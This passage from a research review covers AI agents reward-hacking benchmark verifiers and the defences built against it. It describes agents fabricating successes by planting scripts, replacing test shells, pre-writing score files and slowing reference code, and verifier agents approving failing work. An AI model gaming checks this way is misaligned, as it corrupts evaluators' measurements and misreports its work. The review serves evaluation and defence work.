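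For comparison, a language model given the task, the transcript and the outcome, but no infrastructure records, was right 36% of the time on a sample of 40 runs. That is worse than tossing a coin, so the model's labels may reflect a different definition of reward hacking from the human annotators'. This makes the result weak evidence against reviewing transcripts in general.

The event-based check takes less than two minutes and needs no language model, so an evaluator could run it on every submission. The full audit costs $5 to $10 per run, mostly for the language-model auditors. An evaluator would also have to convert each task to the framework that BenchShield extends, and a bug in BenchShield itself could cause it to pass a run that it should have flagged.

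## Fixing the roles and replaying the result independently

An isolated verifier can still accept a result that nobody could have produced under real conditions. This is a particular problem in security tests, where the agent claims that an outsider could harm a user. To check this claim, the verifier has to establish who took each step and what they were allowed to do, as well as the final outcome.

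Cross-site scripting, a common web flaw, shows the difficulty. A vulnerable site takes input from one user, such as a comment, and puts it in a page, where another user's browser runs it as a script. The script can then act on the site as that second user. Lyu and colleagues asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to find these flaws in open-source web applications. They gave it the source code, a shell, a browser and the passwords for all the test accounts. Their system, RECEIPT, decides which of Claude Code's reports to accept.

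The agent judged its own work poorly. It often fetched a page from the command line, saw its own input in the returned text and reported a flaw, although no browser had run that input. Opening the page in a real browser and checking whether the script runs addresses this problem, but the agent then found ways to make the script run without any flaw in the application.

### Three false confirmations

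One way was for the agent to use its shell on the server to write the script directly into the database, or to add a flaw to the source code and then report it. The browser ran the script, but an outsider couldn't have put it there. This is the same shortcut as writing "refunded" into the status field.

The agent could also bypass the application. It controlled the software that drives the browser, so it could insert the script into the page the verifier was monitoring.

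Finally, the agent could take on a role that no attacker would have. Many applications let administrators add their own HTML, including scripts, and the agent had an administrator's password. Using that feature isn't an attack, because the site's owners already trust their administrators. A script that runs only in the browser of the person who entered it isn't an attack either.

Better protection for the database and the browser would prevent the planting and the bypass, but it wouldn't help in the administrator case, because every step in that case goes through the application's ordinary pages.

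### Four defences

RECEIPT runs two copies of the application, one for the agent to explore and one for the verifier. It doesn't try to stop the agent from misbehaving during the search. To report a flaw, the agent submits a script for the attacker, a web address for the victim to open and a list of actions for the victim to take there. The verifier replays all of this from the beginning in its own copy. If it rejects the submission, it returns feedback and the agent can try again.

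Before each replay, the verifier restores its copy of the application to a saved clean state, so nothing the agent did to the database or source code carries over. Code benchmarks do much the same when they grade in a fresh container. If the attack needs an account or an uploaded file, the attacker's script has to create it through the application's web interface during the replay.

**Limits on the submission.** RECEIPT lets the attacker's script contain any code, because a real attack may take several requests, with later ones depending on earlier replies. The script runs in a separate container that can send web requests to the application but can't reach its shell, database or files. The victim's part can contain only ordinary actions, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a field, which the verifier carries out in a real browser. It can't contain code, because the agent could use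 that code to insert the script directly.

Before the run, the evaluator fixes who counts as the attacker and who as the victim, using the application's security documentation where it exists. For example, the attacker might be a user with few privileges and the victim an administrator. The attacker's script starts with only the attacker's credentials. The verifier's copy of the application has new passwords for all accounts with more privileges than the attacker's, so the agent can't use passwords it learned for them while exploring. To prevent the agent from switching the victim's identity, the verifier handles the victim's login and strips login tokens from the submitted address.

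RECEIPT limits only the rights the attacker starts with, so an attacker who gains administrator rights during the replay through a genuine flaw may still use them. The evaluator fixes the roles in advance, which matters because someone who chose them after seeing a result could pick whichever assignment made the result count.

For each attempt, the verifier generates a secret, random token and gives it to the attacker's script. It also adds a function to the victim's page before the page loads, and accepts the report only if a script in that page calls the function with the right token. A correct call shows that the script came from this attempt and that the attacker controlled part of its content. The token can't show how the script got into the page, so RECEIPT also needs the other three defences.

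Much of this design would work for the repaired refund form. The evaluator would copy the agent's source code into a clean shop, create a customer whose password the agent has never seen, and place an order at a random price. The verifier would request the refund through the form and check that the payment service paid exactly that amount. The random price serves the same purpose as the token, because an agent can't prepare a false payment record for an amount it doesn't know. The verifier would then check that a second customer, who doesn't own the order, can't get a refund. The shop is still harder to protect than RECEIPT's applications, because the agent's code becomes part of the system under test.

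### What each defence changed

Lyu and colleagues added the defences step by step on 27 applications, with the same agent throughout. Precision here is the share of accepted reports that described real flaws.

| Verifier | Reports accepted | True | False acceptances | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Browser check with a token | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
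| Plus a fresh instance | 67 | 13 | 54 | 19% |
| Plus limits on the submission | 32 | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| Plus frozen roles | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |

Precision fell from 45% to 9% when the researchers introduced the browser check, even though it looks stricter than self-judgment. The check would probably have removed most of the errors from the original 11 reports, since many came from mistaking returned text for a running script. But introducing it changed what the agent reported, because the agent now had a definite signal to aim for. It often triggered that signal by running commands on the server to change the database or files. While the earlier errors were mostly misjudgments, many of the new ones were fabricated successes, which an agent with a shell can produce in large numbers.

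An evaluator who tests a new check only on old results would miss this effect, so the check has to be tested against an agent that is trying to pass it.

The number of true findings also rose, from 5 to 14. According to Lyu and colleagues, the self-judging agent often wrongly concluded that it had found a flaw and stopped before finding a real one. When an outside verifier rejects a bad report, the agent has to keep looking. Fresh instances may also have helped, because planting a script no longer counted as a success and the agent had more reason to use its budget to look for real flaws. The last increase, from 13 to 14, is small enough to be due to chance.

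The researchers added the defences in only one order, so the table doesn't isolate the separate effect of each one. The agent also searched again under each arrangement, so the drop from 101 false acceptances to 54 reflects both the reports that the verifier blocked and changes in what the agent tried. Eighteen false acceptances remained when every defence except frozen roles was in place, but frozen roles might have removed many more than 18 if they had been added first.

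The sample is also small, with 14 correct reports out of 14. If each accepted report has the same chance *f* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all 14 are true is (1 − *f*)¹⁴, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.19. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of accepted reports that are false is therefore about 19%. In a larger test on 50 applications, which include these 27, RECEIPT accepted 30 findings and all were true, which lowers the bound to about 10%.

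Even this may be optimistic, because the findings aren't fully independent. Several can come from one application, where a single wrong role could make them all false.

### What the access bought

The larger test compared RECEIPT with the self-judging agent and three black-box scanners on the latest versions of the 50 applications. "Reached" means the tool got past pages such as the login screen and could exercise the application.

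| Method | Applications reached | Reports | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP | 31 | 22 | 0 |
| YuraScanner | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Black Widow | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent judging its own work | 50 | 27 | 10 |
| Agent with RECEIPT | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The scanners handled logins, long sequences of steps and pages that the browser builds dynamically poorly, and they found nothing in the applications they did reach. The self-judging agent had the same access as the agent with RECEIPT but found a third as many real flaws. Only four of its ten findings could be replayed as reported, and the researchers had to repair the other six by hand.

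The comparison with the scanners doesn't isolate the effect of white-box access, because the agent also had a much more capable model. YuraScanner uses a language model too, but only to explore the application before a conventional scanner takes over. A fairer test of access would give the same agent only a browser and an ordinary account. Still, 24 of RECEIPT's 30 findings were previously unknown, and maintainers had acknowledged 12 of those when the paper appeared. These results, on a budget of $20 per application, are a strong reason to grant the access and deal with the reward hacking.

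RECEIPT's perfect precision doesn't measure how many flaws it missed. To estimate that, Lyu and colleagues ran it on 45 targets with a known flaw that had become public only after the model's training data ended. They removed later project history and any text about the flaw, and blocked internet access. The agent found the known flaw in 36% of the targets and a different real flaw in another 13%.

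The researchers attribute the misses to the search. Sometimes the agent never noticed the vulnerable code, and sometimes it suspected the right flaw but couldn't build a submission that RECEIPT accepted. The second kind of miss could also come from a verifier whose limits are too tight. An evaluator could check for this by hand-writing a working submission for each known flaw and seeing whether the verifier accepts it.

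All these results come from one model in one agent program. A more capable agent might find a route that Opus 4.6 didn't. RECEIPT also needs a particular kind of desktop browser, so it doesn't cover pages shown inside mobile apps.

The weakness that worries me least in code and most in practice would be easy to overlook: the evaluator can get the roles wrong.

If someone lists a trusted author of HTML as the attacker, RECEIPT will confirm a documented feature as a flaw on every replay. A saved "clean" state that already contains something unusual would cause a similarly repeatable error. Lyu and colleagues reduce the first risk by excluding roles documented as trusted to add HTML, but some cases remain debatable. In two of the 12 findings they describe individually, the attacker is an administrator. The maintainers patched one and acknowledged the other, which is better evidence of a flaw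 than a second check under the same roles.

### Replaying other kinds of result

RECEIPT's approach should extend to other flaws that leave a clear signal. *Antiproof*, by Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to attacks on servers. To test whether an attacker can read private files, its verifier puts a new secret in a protected file and accepts the attack only if the agent returns that secret. To test whether an attacker can make the server contact another machine, it checks that the secret arrives from the server rather than directly from the agent. CVE-Bench originally didn't check where the connection came from, and agents passed by making it themselves.

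The agent in Antiproof can reach the target only over the network, and people review every test environment by hand. The review is manageable because one environment can be used to test many suspected flaws. The system accepted 510 attacks across 50 projects, and the researchers selected 100 of those attacks for manual review. Antiproof doesn't cover cross-site scripting, because the attacker may control code in the browser where the verifier would look for its signal. RECEIPT can handle that case because it keeps code out of the victim's part of the submission.

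*NICE* (2026), a framework for reproducing known flaws, restricts the evidence instead of the actions. Authors can confirm an attack only with a fixed set of checks, so an agent can't add a check that its own behaviour is bound to pass.

A replay is useful even when the agent has supplied plenty of evidence. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a verifier that examines the logs and responses from an attack and then repeats the attack, because reviewing the evidence can't rule out that the agent made it up. The verifier can rerun short attacks as submitted, but when an attack depends on earlier steps, it has to repeat those steps and collect new evidence.

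But a faithful replay can also repeat a meaningless signal. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examined a published collection of 102 attempts to reproduce known software flaws, each with a script that reports whether the flaw has appeared. Chen compared vulnerable and patched versions of the software, and in 20 of the 30 cases that produced a verdict, the script still reported the flaw after the patch. Chen also tried harmless input in 19 cases, and seven scripts reported the flaw anyway. One script printed its success message whatever happened.

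The figure of 20 may be somewhat too high, because the package sources for some cases were too old to supply the patch. A failed replay also doesn't prove fabrication. In a pilot sample, only three of ten claimed successes gave any signal on a clean system, and most of the others failed because of outdated package sources, compilation errors or faulty scripts.

Evaluators can use the patched version as a control. On the refund task, the verifier should fail the original broken shop. If it doesn't, a pass on the repaired shop is weak evidence that the repair worked. A newly discovered flaw has no patched version yet, so the evaluator has to rely on harmless input and on tying the signal closely to the attack.

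### What makes a verifier independent

RECEIPT's verifier is a fixed program that gathers its own evidence. Many evaluations can't reduce success to one signal, and having a language model check the work may not be enough. The weakest arrangement is for the agent to check its own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They replayed each agent's commands in a fresh environment up to its first complete solution, ran the official verifier on that solution, and compared the verdict with the results of the agent's own checks.

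The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was correct just 52% of the time. An agent's report that its tests found a problem is therefore much more reliable than a report that they found none.

Giving the job to a second agent doesn't necessarily help. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits programming and data tasks among three agents in separate containers. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor does the work from a short brief and the Planner's messages, and a Verifier reads the requirements and gives the verdict. The operating system enforces these permissions. A separate grading script then shows whether the Verifier was right.

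The Verifiers approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the script, or 49%. This share ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. They rejected only 7% of the submissions that passed. Some Verifiers approved without looking at the Executor's evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim to have finished.

These percentages leave out 942 runs in which the Verifier gave no valid verdict, often because of a crash or a time limit. Counting them as correct rejections lowers the 49% to 22%, but that treats a broken run as a successful check. The grading script may also be wrong on some tasks, but on a subset that Kim and colleagues had audited, the Verifiers still approved 39% of failing work.

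The Verifier in TeamBench had its own container and couldn't edit the work, but it also couldn't run commands, so it had to read the code and rely on logs that the Executor had written. This let ordinary mistakes through, and it would be a serious weakness against an agent that wanted to mislead the Verifier. Human verifiers did no better in a small pilot. They approved the work in all 11 sessions with three-person teams, although the average submission met only 60% of the script's checks.

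Enforcing the roles reduced the Verifiers' attempts to edit the Executor's code from 256, when only the prompt assigned the roles, to 72. The pass rates were almost the same, at 43% and 41%, so an evaluator looking only at scores wouldn't have noticed that Verifiers were often doing the work they were supposed to check.

### Writing the tests before seeing the work

*Who Verifies the Builder?*, by Sion and April (2026), adapts three kinds of independence from an engineering standard for checking software. Technical independence means that the verifier doesn't share the conversation, reasoning or files of the builder, the agent that built the program. Managerial independence means that the builder's process can't start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence means that the verifier gains nothing when the builder passes. TeamBench suggests a further requirement, that the verifier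 should be able to run the work itself.

Sion and April also propose that the verifier write its first tests before it sees the code, using only the specification and the names of the functions. It can't change those tests later, but it may add more after it reads the code. If a test fails, the builder receives an example of the failure but not the test itself, so it can't simply write code to fit the test.

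The verifier reads the specification before the code because code can influence how someone reads the specification. Suppose the repaired refund form leaves out the delivery charge. A verifier that reads the code first may assume this is intended and write a test that expects the smaller refund. If it has seen only "exactly the full price", it is more likely to ask whether delivery is included.

Sion and April tested the proposal on three small services with 46 planted faults, running each service five times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the programs. The table shows the average share of faults that each set of tests detected.

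| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Fresh copy of the same model, without seeing the code | 90.6% |
| Fresh copy of the same model, after seeing the code | 93.7% |
| Fresh copy of the same model, before and then after seeing the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, before and then after seeing the code | 85.1% |

A fresh conversation helped, although most faults were easy enough for every set of tests to detect. Switching to another company's model didn't help, but the study included only one such model, so the result may reflect that model's ability more than its independence.

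The table gives only modest support for writing the tests first. A verifier that had read the code detected slightly more faults than one that hadn't. The clearer benefit was finding gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service, and the Claude verifiers that started without the code raised two of them in most runs. The verifier that saw the code from the start never did, and neither did GPT-5.5. The builder wrote a correct program every time and didn't try to game the tests, so the study can't show how well the method works against an agent that does.

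The independent tests introduced errors of their own. If Sion and April had used them to decide which programs to release, the combined tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. The main cause was a bug in the software that ran the tests, which made any test that needed an input value fail on every program. With the bug fixed, they would still have blocked a correct program in eight runs. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong about the specification, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. The bug was discovered because a builder replied that the tests were at fault and left its code unchanged.

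*VerifierBench* (2026) found the same tendency more widely, across 36 configurations. Verification programs written by agents accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. In the records the researchers analysed, most false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, correct or not. TeamBench's Verifiers had the opposite fault, perhaps because they could only read and give an opinion, whereas a verification program turns each mistaken assumption into a fixed condition for passing. Testing a verifier on a set of hand-built results would expose either fault before it scores an agent.

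## Attacking and repairing the verifier before release

Hand-built results test a verifier only against the shortcuts its designer has thought of. To find others, an evaluator can tell an agent to pass the test without doing the work, repair whatever flaws the agent exploits, and let it try again. One round is rarely enough, because blocking one shortcut often leaves another open.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June 2026, estimates how common these openings are. Three leading models attacked 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They saw the task description but not the verifier's code, and a language-model judge excluded honest solutions. The models hacked 323 of the tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy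 process that looked like the display program, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed them. A repair that blocks only one of these tricks leaves the task hackable.

The 16% is uncertain. In October, Zeng and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, described an audit with the same three models and the same total of 3,632 hacking runs, but they counted 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, they counted 47 of 89 tasks instead of 13. Since the number of runs is identical, the difference probably comes from how the researchers matched runs to tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

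### The hacker–fixer loop

The June paper proposes an automatic procedure with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver.

1. The solver first attempts the original task honestly. If it fails four times, the evaluator leaves the task out, because there would be no way to tell whether later repairs had made it impossible.
2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. After each failure, it receives a summary of what it tried.
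3. If the hacker succeeds, the fixer reads its trajectory and edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit. The fixer can also decide that the run was honest and change nothing.
4. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired verifier. The loop ends when all three attempts fail or after ten rounds.

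On the refund task, the hacker might write "refunded" into the database. The fixer might then require exactly one payment of the full price. If the payment service splits the solver's legitimate refund into two payments, the solver fails, and the fixer has to find a better check, such as whether the payments add up to the full price.

The researchers let the hacker read the verifier's code, an advantage they didn't expect a tested agent to have. This helped on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the running time of the agent's program. A hacker that had read the code raised its score by slowing down the reference program, reaching a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No hacker used this trick in 49 attempts without the code.

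Fixers also shared their repairs to common grading code. The final verifier for one KernelBench task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

### What happened to honest solutions

On KernelBench, the loop used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired verifier against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's success rate fell from 62% to 0% when they gave it descriptions of 15 published exploits, and from 76% to 0% when they did not. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without the descriptions fell from 61% to 0%.

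These figures come from one task, multiplying square matrices, although the other tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same verifier. The attackers wrote their programs once, without seeing the verifier, and the researchers rescored the same programs after each round of repairs. The 0% therefore doesn't cover an attacker that can study the repaired verifier.

The verifier the loop produced also rejected every honest solution in the test. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's fixed reference solution instead of a solver agent. The task instructions demonstrate the standard function for loading custom graphics code, but the reference doesn't use it, so the reference kept passing after a repair had broken that function. One fixer noticed and corrected the fault, but later rounds copied the faulty repair back from other tasks.

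The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let the solution pass. The fixer relaxed two defences. The pass rate for honest solutions recovered to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, while attack success stayed at 0%.

Results were more mixed on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where the loop included a real solver agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17% without help, but only from 50% to 39% when it had descriptions of published exploits. The repairs also lowered its honest pass rate from 76% to 65%.

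The solver didn't prevent repairs from rejecting some honest solutions, because each repair only had to accept one. In one task, the agent had to debug a program for logistic regression, a common statistical method. The fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test blocked programs that falsely reported success, but it also failed honest programs that used regularisation, a standard way to avoid overfitting.

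A few tasks need a different environment rather than a better verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

The researchers estimate that they spent about $5,000 on model calls for all hardening runs, comparisons and tests on both benchmarks. The main KernelBench experiments took about 48 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

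### Weaker attackers against stronger agents

Before releasing a benchmark, an evaluator can attack it only with the models available at the time, but stronger models will take the test later. Zeng and colleagues examined whether a weaker model can harden a verifier against stronger ones. They used GPT-5.6-Luna as both hacker and fixer on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks whose grading they had already moved into fresh containers. The loop of attacks and repairs ran for up to 15 rounds, and the fixer could also change which files the verifier received from the agent.

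Each repair had to pass three checks. A reviewing model rejected patches that removed a meaningful test or changed what the task required. All the stored honest solutions still had to pass. A solver that had seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier also had to complete the task. In an image classification task, one repair accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver's program failed because it needed a file that the repair no longer passed to the verifier. The fixer put the file back on the list of files to pass.

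The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the fresh containers, before and after the loop:

| Model | Attack, no help | Attack, hints about known exploits | Attack, could read the verifier | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 19.9% → 7.8% | 3.9% → 2.3% | 89.9% → 49.3% | 91.2% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.1% → 12.1% | 18.3% → 5.2% | 96.1% → 63.1% | 94.4% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.9% → 8.2% | 3.3% → 1.0% | 78.4% → 40.2% | 81.4% → 79.1% |

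The weaker model clearly made the tasks harder for stronger models to hack, with little harm to honest work. But the tasks were still vulnerable to an agent that could read the verifier. With that access, Opus 5 hacked 72% of them at least once in three attempts.

Luna also needed to read the verifier. When the researchers withheld the code from the hacker during the loop, Opus 5's attack success rate with access to the code ended at 91% instead of 63%. Without the fresh containers, it ended at 93%. Removing the three checks on repairs lowered it to 58% but also lowered honest success from 91% to 71%. A falling attack rate may only mean that the verifier rejects more of everything, so an evaluator should report both rates.

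Alternating attacks and repairs also appeared to work better than collecting many exploits and repairing the verifier once. On the Astropy task, after the fixer limited the submission to one file, the hacker disabled the comparison function that the tests relied on. When the fixer wrote a new function, the hacker overwrote it, and later it skipped tests or made them stop early. The loop's final verifier resisted all three of Opus 5's attacks. All three succeeded against a verifier repaired only once, after a batch of attacks on the original version, which still relied on the first comparison function. Across the 102 tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 83% of attempts against verifiers repaired once under the same three checks. The single repair used much less computation, so part of the loop's advantage may come from the extra computation.

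The full loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in model calls, excluding some of the judging and reviewing. On KernelBench, where GPT-5.6-Terra did the hardening, it cost $4.42 per task. Attacks on KernelBench almost never succeeded when the attacker couldn't see the verifier's code, but Opus 5 still succeeded in 81% of attempts when it could. The June result of 0% would probably be much worse under the same test.

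The researchers also selected Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the results don't show how well the method works on tasks whose flaws are too subtle for the weaker model. The method will probably do worst on those tasks.

Some designers have a person oversee the repairs. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks in which agents make real software run faster. An agent attacked each verifier with invalid, incomplete and hard-coded solutions, and with programs that skipped part of the work. A human reviewer asked for fixes before approving the task. Preparing a task, which also included choosing the workload and checking the measurements, took an average of 9.1 hours and $11.35 in agent costs.

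### Why some benchmarks resisted patching

After auditing ten benchmarks with BenchJack, the team behind *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* had a coding agent patch the flaws. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits. The team then ran BenchJack again, and it found a new exploit for every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the new exploit | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 52 of 812 | Gave one answer containing every number from 0 to 999 and several common replies |
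| OSWorld | 29 of 369 | Waited three times, then declared the task impossible |
| AgentBench | 135 of 903 | Put fake programs in the container where some checks run |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 | Mostly put test configuration files in subfolders, where the clean-up missed them |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 | Changed a function in a library that the scorer also uses |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 | Added code that runs when the tests load the project |
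| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Made fake test programs too large for the clean-up to delete |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 | Replaced the command shell that runs the tests |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Matched test rows to the original public data |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | Wrote the score file in advance |

The patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half only on the first four benchmarks. On most of the others, the agent still controlled something the check depended on. In Terminal-Bench, for example, the agent is an administrator in the container where the tests run. The patch put secret random markers around the test output so the verifier would ignore anything printed elsewhere. But the new exploit replaced the shell with a fake one that printed passing results between the genuine markers.

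Patches that relied on blocklists failed in a similar way. The patch for SWE-bench Verified banned the configuration file used in the original exploit and several related files. The new exploit put its code in an ordinary project file that the tests loaded automatically. The code printed a pass for each test and ended the program before any real test ran. The evaluator can keep extending the blocklist, but an agent whose code runs alongside the tests has many other places to put an exploit.

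The team concluded that patches held best when the verifier's data came from a user, process or container other than the agent's. SWE-bench Pro came closer to this separation than SWE-bench Verified. Its patches made the evaluator's folder in the container read-only, cut off the network and had the host computer interpret the test logs. The new exploit worked only on Python projects, whose tests still loaded the agent's configuration files.

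The MLE-bench patch removed the hidden answers from the agent's container, but the test rows and their labels were still in the public Kaggle data, where an agent could look them up. Isolating the grader better wouldn't prevent this. The evaluator would need to cut off access to the public data or prepare test data that nobody can match to it.

The team continued with the four benchmarks where patching had worked best. After three rounds, BenchJack could hack less than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

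This loop had an attacker and a defender but no solver, and some of its patches would also have blocked honest work. One OSWorld patch gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own machine. One MLE-bench patch requires agents to beat the gold-medal threshold rather than match it. This stopped the exploit on one task only because the threshold was a perfect score, so an honest agent couldn't win gold either. Some of the improvement on OSWorld may therefore come from tasks that no agent can pass.

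### Blocking a route and closing off the information

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI followed three repairs and found that testing a repair by replaying the exploit that prompted it can give false reassurance. They distinguish route closure, where the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information, from empirical channel closure, where no agent in a fresh set of runs reaches that information by any route.

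The first repair concerned a SWE-bench Pro task on the automation software Ansible. An agent had copied the developers' fix from the project's history. The task's settings also named the commit that contained the fix, but the software that ran the task ignored that field, so deleting it would not have prevented the copying. The repair had to change the container image that the agent received. After this change, the recorded command for copying the fix failed, and fresh agents solved the task honestly.

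In a task from Agents' Last Exam, agents had to build a digital description of an industrial robot arm. Three models had found an existing description online, each in a different place. Blocking only those addresses would have left any other copies available, so the repair blocked all external network access. After that, no agent reached the description, and only one of nine new attempts passed. That pass showed the task was still possible without the download, though much harder than the earlier scores had suggested.

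The third repair shows why replaying a recorded command isn't enough to test a repair. The researchers removed the fix from the history of another SWE-bench Pro project, and the recorded command then failed. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. The researchers deleted that copy and did a new set of runs with two models. One run passed honestly, and none accessed the protected material.

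These three cases show that an evaluator needs to list the other copies of an answer before deciding that a repair is complete, and then run new agents that are free to look for copies the list missed. Three cases are too few to show how often repairs miss a copy.

### When a model does some of the judging

Some results need a language model to judge them, such as whether an email says what the user asked for. An agent can try to exploit the judge, and a fixer can't always replace it with an exact test, but the evaluator can still give the judge less to decide.

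In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) attacked and repaired their verifier before releasing a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. The verifier compares every action that changes the phone's data with a list of required actions. It checks fixed values such as identification numbers for exact matches, and uses a language model only for flexible ones such as message text. It also checks the order and timing of the actions, and runs what the paper calls "anti-hacking checks" on their content.

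On 450 human-labelled runs, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone, which also rejected more of the good runs. Splitting up the judgment clearly helped, but the verifier's accuracy on labelled runs doesn't show that it can resist attack, because an agent trained against the judge has a reason to search for the few messages that it wrongly accepts. The evaluator should also attack the judge with messages written to win its approval, and check that any defence still accepts honest messages in an unusual style.

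### When the attacks stop succeeding

If an exploit works again from a clean start, that version of the task is hackable. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the task is secure, because another model, a different idea or a few more attempts might succeed.

In one of Zeng and colleagues' KernelBench tasks, the goal was to write a faster program for averaging a large table of numbers. The hacker first overwrote the saved correct answers. In later attacks it read those answers, altered the reference program, returned correct results during the accuracy check but zeros during the timing, and stored one correct result to reuse. The fixer blocked each attack. The hacker's next three attempts failed, and the loop labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 then cheated in a new way, by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

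Three failed attacks are too few to show that a verifier is secure. An attacker that succeeds in one attempt out of five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). To conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker's success rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 independent attempts without a success, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Attempts by the same model may not be independent, because it tends to return to the same ideas. Even after 59 failures, the conclusion would apply only to that attacker with the same access and time limit.

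An evaluator who reports that a verifier survived attack should also state which models attacked it, whether they could read its code, how many attempts they had, and how many legitimate solutions still passed. The evaluator has to run the attacks again when a stronger model appears or someone changes the task's files.

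## Auditing the runs that passed and correcting the score

Attacks on a verifier show how an agent could pass by cheating. To find out whether a score is inflated, the evaluator has to review what agents did in the runs that passed, decide which passes they earned, and recalculate the score.

Evaluators don't have time to read thousands of long trajectories closely, and reading a few isn't enough. If 1% of passing runs are hacks, a random sample of 20 passing runs has an 82% chance of containing none (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Evaluators therefore use language models for most of the reading and have people check the models' work.

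### A procedure for reading trajectories

1. A program searches each passing trajectory for known signs of hacking. On the refund task, these would include a command that writes to the orders table or an edit to the test script. On a coding task, they would include reading later commits, contacting outside websites and opening the verifier's files.
2. A language model reads every pass, including those the program didn't flag, along with the task, the submission and the verifier's output. It judges whether the agent earned the pass.
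3. Another model argues the other side. If the first judge accepted the pass, this one looks for proof of a hack. If the first judge rejected it, this one tests whether the evidence holds up. A third model settles disagreements.
4. People check a sample by hand. The sample has to include passes that no model flagged, because otherwise nobody learns what the models miss.

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI used a similar method. Their opposing judge looked for a hack that the first judge had missed, but it wasn't shown the first judge's verdict, so it couldn't simply copy it. Disagreements between the judges changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

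Getting a judge to apply the right standard is harder. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a judge that flags too much, for example every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People review the flags and tighten the judge's instructions, keeping their labels so they can test each new version on the same runs. Reviewing is faster if the judge gives the number of the message where the suspicious step occurs.

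CAISI found that its judges needed more context than the transcript. They struggled to determine whether a run had passed, so CAISI gave them the result. On hacking puzzles, they flagged honest solutions as unintended because puzzle designers hide the secret string in many different ways. They became much more reliable once they had the official write-up. Examples of what to flag and what not to flag also helped. CAISI uses several models as judges, partly because disagreement between them about a run often exposes an unclear rule.

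Some of those unclear rules were in the agent's instructions. In its prompt for CVE-Bench, CAISI had forbidden the agent to look up further details of the security flaw it was supposed to exploit. But CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. It therefore rewrote the prompt to allow this and forbid only outside analyses and exploit code. It also added a warning that an agent will fail if it takes the server down without using the intended flaw. The judges raised fewer false alarms with clearer rules like these.

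An audit of passing runs misses failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found to be much more common than successful ones. All the models it examined tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. These attempts matter for studying how a model behaves, but they don't inflate its score.

### Scale AI's three labels

Luo and colleagues applied their procedure to 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. The judges gave each pass one of three labels. A legitimate pass reflects the capability the task was meant to test, and the judges assumed a pass was legitimate unless they found evidence against it. An unearned pass doesn't reflect that capability. An unearned violation is an unearned pass with evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut or misrepresented its work in a way that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade.

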